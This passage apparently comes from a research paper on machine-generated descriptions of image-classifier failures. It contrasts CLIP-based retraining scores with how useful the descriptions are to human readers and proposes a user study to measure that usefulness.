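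*GH-ESD* (2025) argues that finding failures at scale will probably require combining automated search more closely with human reasoning, and presents an interactive tool as a first step. None of these studies tested whether people given a machine-written description could predict or repair a classifier's mistakes.

### Words for a reader and words for CLIP

Words can score well on the retraining test by helping CLIP divide images into groups, even if they don't tell a reader where the classifier fails. DEXTER's words for blond hair led to a high score on CelebA, but someone who saw only "woman, person, head, girl" would not know whether the classifier did well or badly on women.

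A true description that anyone could understand may also score poorly. In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues gave the example of a model that detects 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. "Tennis rackets without people" is a clear and useful description for an engineer. But the researchers cite earlier work showing that CLIP treats a phrase much like an unordered collection of words, so this one might retrieve pictures with people in them. If it did, the pseudo-groups would be poor and the score might be low.

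False descriptions can also matter more to an engineer than to the score. Adding the meaningless word "face" to "man" hardly changed B2T's score on CelebA. But an engineer who received one true description and one false one, and believed both, might spend half the budget for new photographs on the wrong kind.

A study could measure usefulness to readers directly by giving each participant one method's description and showing them pairs of new photographs from the same class. The classifier would be right about one photograph in each pair, and the participant would have to pick the one it got wrong. For example, a classifier might be right about 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of those on water, with equal numbers of each. A participant who understood the description "forest" as a warning could pick the bird on land when the backgrounds differed, guess when they matched, and be right about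 75% of the time. A control group would receive random words, to show how well people do without a useful description.
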